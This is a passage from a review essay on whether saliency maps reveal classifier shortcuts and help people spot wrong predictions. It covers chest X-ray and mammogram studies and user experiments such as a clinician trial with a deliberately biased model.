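Maps have been better at revealing cues confined to one part of the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained CNNs on COVID-19 pictures from one source and healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, a common practice at the time. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The saliency maps often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To test whether the networks used the markers, as the maps suggested, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Inserting the marker more common among COVID-19 pictures raised the predicted odds of the disease,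 and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

Finding shortcuts this way requires experts to review large sets of maps, as *RoentMod* (2025) points out, but a doctor assessing one patient has only one map.

### Three hundred thousand decisions

Developers often support their maps by asking clinicians whether the maps look sensible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a CNN that sorts chest X-rays into nine groups, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5. They noted heat on visible artefacts in 9% of the maps. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether the maps of wrong predictions look different.

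Chapagai and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the maps warn of wrong predictions. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested both on 25,554 images, of which 21,834 came from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network predicted whether up to 12 findings were present in each image, for a total of 303,768 predictions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

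The first test measured localisation, using 520 findings that radiologists had marked on the Stanford pictures. A second group of radiologists pointed to the same findings, and the points they chose fell inside the marked area in 88.8% of cases. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside it in 57.5% of cases for the CNN and 38.1% for the transformer.

A hospital has no such outlines for new patients, so an alarm needs a signal that works without them. Chapagai and colleagues used the concentration of heat on the chest,

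$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}} .$$

If the chest covers half of the picture and receives 80% of the heat, $E$ is 1.6, about the median for the CNN's flags. More heat on a side marker or the edge of the picture would lower $E$. The study compared this signal with the network's confidence, which is the distance between its output and the threshold for a flag. Each score in the table is the probability that a random correct flag ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns are for detectors that combine confidence with a check of whether the output changes when the picture is mirrored.

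| CNN flags at | False flags | Confidence | Heat on chest | Combined, no map | Combined, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 63.6% | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Stanford | 47.1% | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Hanoi | 56.6% | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |

They fitted the combined detectors on half of the NIH test patients and applied them unchanged everywhere else, as a company would with a finished product. Adding the map improved error detection by at most 0.011 for either network at any site, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, adding the map made the CNN's detector worse by 0.023.

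The CNN's confidence was a modest but usable signal of which flags were false. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of its flags lowered the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half whose maps had the most heat on the chest lowered it only to 50.3%, and at the NIH this heat rule raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### Why the maps passed one test and failed the other

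Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-scrambling test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer, the CNN's new maps had an average correlation of 0.03 with the old ones. The test shows that the maps change when a trained network's weights are scrambled, but not whether they differ between its right and wrong answers, which the same weights produce.

A network raises a confident false alarm when something in the image gives it strong evidence for the finding. A CAM only breaks the score down by location, so its heat lies wherever that evidence was, which for these networks was usually the chest. Fewer than 3% of the CNN's flags had less heat on the chest than an even spread would give, and the median heat on the chest was similar for correct and false flags.

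Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found a similar result using Integrated Gradients on chest X-rays from Hanoi. Even when a network predicted the wrong disease, its map highlighted areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal more often than chance would predict. Such a map shows a real abnormality under the wrong name, much as a map for a supposedly wrong ImageNet answer may show a second object in the photograph.

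Chapagai and colleagues' signal is also coarse. A drain lies in the chest, so a network that relied on drains would score well on $E$. A signal that separated the drain from the lung might do better, but building it would require knowing that drains were the problem. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one summary of the maps and that others, such as disagreement between methods, might behave differently.

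### A rule that reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted there treated concentrated heat as a mild sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heat were more often correct, so the detector rated flags that were more likely to be correct as less reliable. Results from SHAP and LIME, which covers random parts of the picture and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM's between the two sites, so the reversal wasn't peculiar to one method.

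A change in the mix of findings can produce such a reversal. Maps for an enlarged heart are more concentrated on the chest (median 1.94 at the NIH) than maps for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung (1.44). Suppose that 30% of the enlarged-heart flags and 50% of the infiltration flags are correct at one hospital, while 80% of the enlarged-heart flags and 30% of the infiltration flags are correct at another. Concentrated heat would then go with wrong answers at the first hospital and right answers at the second. The map would not help a doctor at either hospital decide which of two enlarged-heart flags to believe.

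Chapagai and colleagues think this explains much of what they saw, because the signal was close to chance within single findings at both sites. The labels also differed. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some "false" flags there were probably real findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. When the team refitted the detector with local labels at each site, the map had the right sign in Hanoi but still didn't significantly improve the detection of false flags at any site.

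### Dense breasts

Dense breast tissue can hide tumours in a mammogram because both often look white. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, asked whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts and, if so, whether the cause is the image, the classifier or the map. The study used 1,345 mammograms with a malignant lesion that a radiologist had outlined, three types of CNN, and maps from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

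The Grad-CAM peak landed within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. For Grad-CAM, the ratio of heat per pixel on the lesion to heat per pixel on the rest of the breast was 45% lower in dense breasts. However, 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts were calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, against 31.8% in the other group, and all the maps did worse on calcifications than on solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for such differences, the gap in this ratio between dense and other breasts was small for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. For Occlusion the gap remained significant, mostly because of one of the three CNNs, but it lost significance when the adjustment could differ between methods.

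Jaheen also ran controls that most studies of heatmaps lack. One was a simple filter that highlights small spots by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one. The filter uses no classifier, yet it also gave lesions in dense breasts less heat, so part of the gap comes from the images themselves. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than the filter, but only occlusion's difference from the filter remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A second control replaced every learned weight with a random one. The maps of these random networks showed no gap between dense and other breasts, so the gap in the saliency maps depends on what the classifiers learned.

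As a last control, Jaheen filled in the lesion with texture from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell, then subtracted the fall produced by filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. Some of that difference remained after adjusting for case mix, though Jaheen added the adjusted analysis later and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. A map that misses a tumour in a dense breast may therefore show fairly accurately that the classifier made less use of the tumour.

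Every picture contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the data leave out cancers completely hidden by dense tissue. The mammograms are also all scans of old film.

The type of network can matter as much as the type of tissue. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from four CNNs and a transformer on lung-cancer CT scans. The maps highlighted the edges of the image for the DenseNet and the tumours for the transformer. The comparison uses ten sample images, and the paper's abstract reaches the opposite conclusion about the transformer, so the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

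### Where the maps did well

The CNN in Chapagai and colleagues' study located some findings reliably. The peak of its saliency map fell inside the marked area for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. The heart is large and in a fixed place, which explains part of that success. The peak also did better on Stanford findings that the network had flagged (68.7%) than on all marked findings there (54.1%). *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much higher figure for a whole set of images, with the peak hitting the tumour in 91% of 912 images, but that is one study with one model.

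CNN maps also compare well with those of newer models. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an X-ray, and included two chest X-ray CNNs for comparison. Both CNNs' Grad-CAM maps beat shuffled controls on every localisation measure. The DenseNet's peak fell inside the radiologist's outline in 37.5% of cases, against 25% for the shuffled control. The CNN maps therefore carry information about location, though the DenseNet's peak missed the outline in most cases. For most of the vision-language models, the attention heatmaps were slightly hotter on patches whose removal mattered less to the answer.

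A hospital could also track how concentrated the maps' heat is on the chest, averaged for each finding, to notice without any labels that its pictures or patients had changed. The CNN's heat was less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi than for the same findings at the NIH. A single average over all findings would have missed the change, because it hardly moved at either site. This tracking wouldn't show whether the predictions had become worse. In Hanoi, the network's average AUC was higher than at the NIH (0.893 against 0.829), possibly because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

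The maps were most informative about findings that the CNN had missed. Where it wrongly answered "no", the heat for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than where "no" was correct. When one image of each kind was compared, the missed finding had the more concentrated heat 65% of the time at the NIH, 70% at Stanford and 78% in Hanoi. These were near misses, with strong evidence that fell just below the threshold. Zain and colleagues similarly classed 51.4% of one transformer's misses as "attentive" rather than "blind".

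The CNN's confidence already provides most of this warning, because the score for a near miss lies close to the threshold. After refitting with local labels, adding the map improved detection of the CNN's missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues would rather use those labelled cases to reset the thresholds. At Stanford, the CNN caught 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although it still ranked the images well by likelihood of fluid (AUC 0.83).

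### Errors whose cause nobody knows

In all these studies, a radiologist's outline marks the disease, not what the network used. The 42.5% of the CNN's peaks that missed the outline at Stanford therefore include both faulty maps and maps that correctly show the network using evidence elsewhere. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which two versions of a network classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, but the Grad-CAM peak hit the tumour less than 13% of the time. The paper says these results don't establish whether anything outside the tumour contributed to the answers.

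One remedy is to edit the images first. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) takes X-rays on which experts have marked a finding, alters the marked region with an image generator, and keeps only the cases where the model's answer changes. The region certainly mattered in those cases, so a map that leaves it blank has missed something. But the filter removes every case where the model ignored the disease and relied on a drain or a side marker, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

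Networks can also rely on cues that people cannot see. Achara and colleagues describe their earlier finding that networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans relied on such signs of the patient's sex and race. A faithful heatmap for this kind of network would presumably highlight brain tissue, so a doctor would have no reason to object to it.

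## Experiments with people who read the maps

In Chapagai and colleagues' hospital study, a formula turned each heatmap into a number, and the number hardly helped to spot wrong predictions. A person might learn more from the same map, since people can recognise a drain or a collarbone. Researchers have tested whether seeing maps helps people predict what a network will do with a new picture, and whether it helps them notice that the network is wrong.

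Researchers usually split people into groups at random. Everyone sees the same pictures and the network's answers to them, but only some groups also see heatmaps. The group without maps matters because people can guess many of a network's answers from the pictures alone.

### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an experiment with 64 people who had a technical background. The network was a VGG16 retrained on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often contain several objects. Each participant predicted whether the network would detect a cat (or, in half of the cases, a horse) in each of 14 new photographs.

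To help with each prediction, the researchers supplied 12 similar training pictures with the network's results. In six the network had correctly found the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw a map for each of the 12 pictures, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

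People shown saliency maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without maps (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 correct predictions instead of 7.7. Seeing the network's class scores made no significant difference.

Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. Across all groups, people correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. People who saw maps correctly predicted 49.2% of the false alarms and 43.8% of the misses, which implies about 45% and 30% for people who did not. Almost all of the gain therefore came from photographs that the network got wrong, although even with maps people did no better than chance on those. Alqaraawi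 and colleagues warn against reading much into such breakdowns, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs.

Participants also named the features they thought the network responded to. Features that a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. The rest were general properties such as background, colour and blur. For horses, people with maps more often named the legs, tail and belly, while people without maps more often named the background. Trees behind the horse counted as background, so the maps drew people's attention towards the labelled object and away from the unlabelled ones. The study can't show whether this was a mistake, because nobody measured how much the network relied on the trees.

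### Wolves, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that compared six saliency methods on three tasks. It analysed data from about 240 people per task, in eight groups of about 30. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new pictures. Six groups saw maps while studying, each from a different method. A seventh saw no maps. The eighth saw sham maps from a program that predicts which parts of a picture catch the eye and does not use the network. The new pictures had no maps, because a map could give away the answer without explaining anything.

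In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, which it often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, the network got half of the pictures wrong, so recognising the animals did not help people predict its answers. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

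| Maps seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

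Colin and colleagues score a method by dividing people's accuracy with its maps by the accuracy without maps, so Grad-CAM scores 82.5/61.6 = 1.34 on the huskies. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of the picture, were significantly better than no map on that task. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map on the leaves, and no method helped on the foxes. The sham maps did not help much on any task, so the gains on the huskies and leaves came from what the maps showed and not from the extra attention that any heatmap might attract.

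Colin and colleagues considered whether the maps failed on the foxes because they were unfaithful or too complicated. The fox maps did not do unusually badly in a pixel-deletion test of faithfulness, and on the other two tasks some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The fox maps were also not unusually complicated, judging by how well they compressed as image files.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. To test this, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The maps helped less when these regions looked more alike, and the regions for the foxes looked very alike. However, this correlation covers only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and pictures. The ImageNet result rests on a single pair of classes, which the researchers chose because the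 network often confused them.

*CRAFT* (2022) tests this further by adding some of the information that saliency maps leave out. The method finds recurring patterns in a network's responses, shows the reader sample patches of each pattern and marks where the pattern occurs in a picture. In the same experiment, it beat all the saliency maps on the huskies and the leaves, where maps already worked, but did no better than no explanation on the foxes. The missing information was meant to explain why maps failed on the foxes, yet supplying some of it did not help there. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, raises another possibility, that some networks may use strategies so unlike a person's that no heatmap makes them predictable.

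### Believing a wrong answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether people can use maps to tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They recruited 950 crowd workers for 19 studies of 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a picture with a single prediction and its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the class names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the objects.

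With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet pictures, they believed 70.8% and 55.2%. The maps therefore gave people some reason to doubt wrong predictions on ImageNet, but very little on birds.

In a second task, people saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own map, and had to choose the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. Grad-CAM maps were least useful when the network had made a mistake. On birds, people with these maps chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

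HIVE had no group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to base its answers on. It therefore shows that people often believe wrong answers that come with a map, but not that the map causes the belief. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, where half the participants saw no maps, participants also expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely. This objection applies less to the choice between four predictions, because that task has a right answer.

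Participants still valued the explanations. Across all the methods, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

Some recent studies measure only people's opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map made them trust the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of paintings and ranked seven maps of each. In HIVE, people also found maps for wrong answers convincing, which is a reason for caution about high ratings.

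### Clinicians and a model that detected age

The most realistic test of whether maps protect people from a bad model is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

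| Help from AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out that the maps undid more than half of the harm or added to it. Clinicians who saw the maps still did clearly worse than with no AI.

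The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray with the saliency map of a model that the team had trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The map highlighted bones outside the lungs, as a faithful map of an age model would be expected to, since bone density falls with age. This was a warning that the model might not be detecting pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it in the patient, who did not have it.

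Maps from a good model also added little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. In this study and the previous one, the prediction changed people's accuracy far more than the map did. The review also describes a study of 118 people without medical training, who found altered images that would change the network's answer easier to understand, more trustworthy and more satisfying than two kinds of saliency map. These ratings don't show whether the altered images led to better decisions.

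### Pictures with several objects

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (June 2026), Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues tested maps on pictures with at least two objects. They studied models that match images with text, not CNN classifiers. Users can request a map for any word with such a model, and the map for "sheep" may highlight a dog when the picture contains no sheep.

The model represents each word as a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the lists for "dog" and "sheep", and a saliency method is linear in the word's list, then

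$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}},$$

where $V$ stands for a map and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Between the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $\cos\theta$ averages 0.59. If $V_{\text{rest}}$ is small, the map for "sheep" is a fainter copy of the map for "dog", and once the software has rescaled both, they look the same.

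Before drawing the map, Bilgiç and colleagues remove the part of the word's list that related words share. They showed 200 people heatmaps with and without this correction and asked which class the model was focusing on. With the correction, participants identified the class more accurately, felt more confident and trusted the maps more.

The question measures whether people can work out which word a map belongs to, not whether they can predict the model's answer or notice a mistake. The correction also changes the query, so the clearer map explains the model's score for an altered "sheep" instead of its score for the original word. As with the maps that subtract one class from another, a map may become easier to read by leaving out evidence the model used.

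### The reader supplies the name

A saliency map marks a place, and readers' habit of naming what is there could explain many of these results. If the heat covers a train, the network seems to have learned what trains look like, and if it covers the rails, the network seems to have made a mistake. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a map with heat on the rails under a correctly detected train. Their caption suggests, as one possible interpretation, that the CNN has learned to recognise trains when rails are present. That may be right, but the map is equally compatible with a network that would also recognise the train without rails.

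The results on huskies and foxes fit this account. The maps helped with the huskies because readers could name the hot area as snow, and snow was the actual rule. They were useless with the foxes, where readers would give the hot areas of both classes the same name, perhaps "ears" or "snout". The answers about horses also fit, since people with maps mostly listed parts of the horse.

The results for leaves fit less well. Participants on that task had no training in botany and probably knew few names for vein patterns, but the best maps raised their accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. Showing people where to look evidently helps them compare pictures even when they can't name what they are comparing.

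HIVE also gives little support to the idea that heat on the object convinces people. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and localisation. This was a weak test, because the class names were hidden and participants could not check the heat against a label. When the researchers revealed the true label of ImageNet pictures, people with Grad-CAM maps chose the correct prediction 49.2% of the time where the network was right, compared with 51.2% without the label. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may lead people to prefer heat on the named object. With 50 people in each study, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

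The clinicians' results are the hardest to reconcile with the account. A heatmap that highlights a collarbone should look wrong to anyone searching for pneumonia, but the maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Some clinicians may have ignored the maps, and others may have assumed that the model had found something they had missed. The trial's results can't distinguish between these possibilities. They do suggest that an odd heatmap is a weaker warning than the account implies, at least when it appears with a confident prediction.

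None of these experiments kept the heat the same and changed only the label, so the idea that the reader's own naming causes the misreading remains a conjecture. An easy test would show one group a map with heat on a train's engine and another group a map with heat on the rails, both from the same network. Both groups would then predict the network's answers for a train without rails and for an empty track. If the conjecture is right, the first group will be too confident that the network gets the empty track right, and the second will wrongly expect it to miss the train without rails.

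For video, controlled experiments of this kind are hard to find. The closest evidence is Atrey and colleagues' survey of research on game-playing agents, which found that researchers seldom tested the claims they based on saliency maps. A moving heatmap may invite even more interpretation than a still one, because readers can infer a sequence of events as well as identify an object. If the heat moves from a player's racket to the ball, for example, the network seems to be following the stroke, but in a network such as C3D the blending alone could produce that movement.
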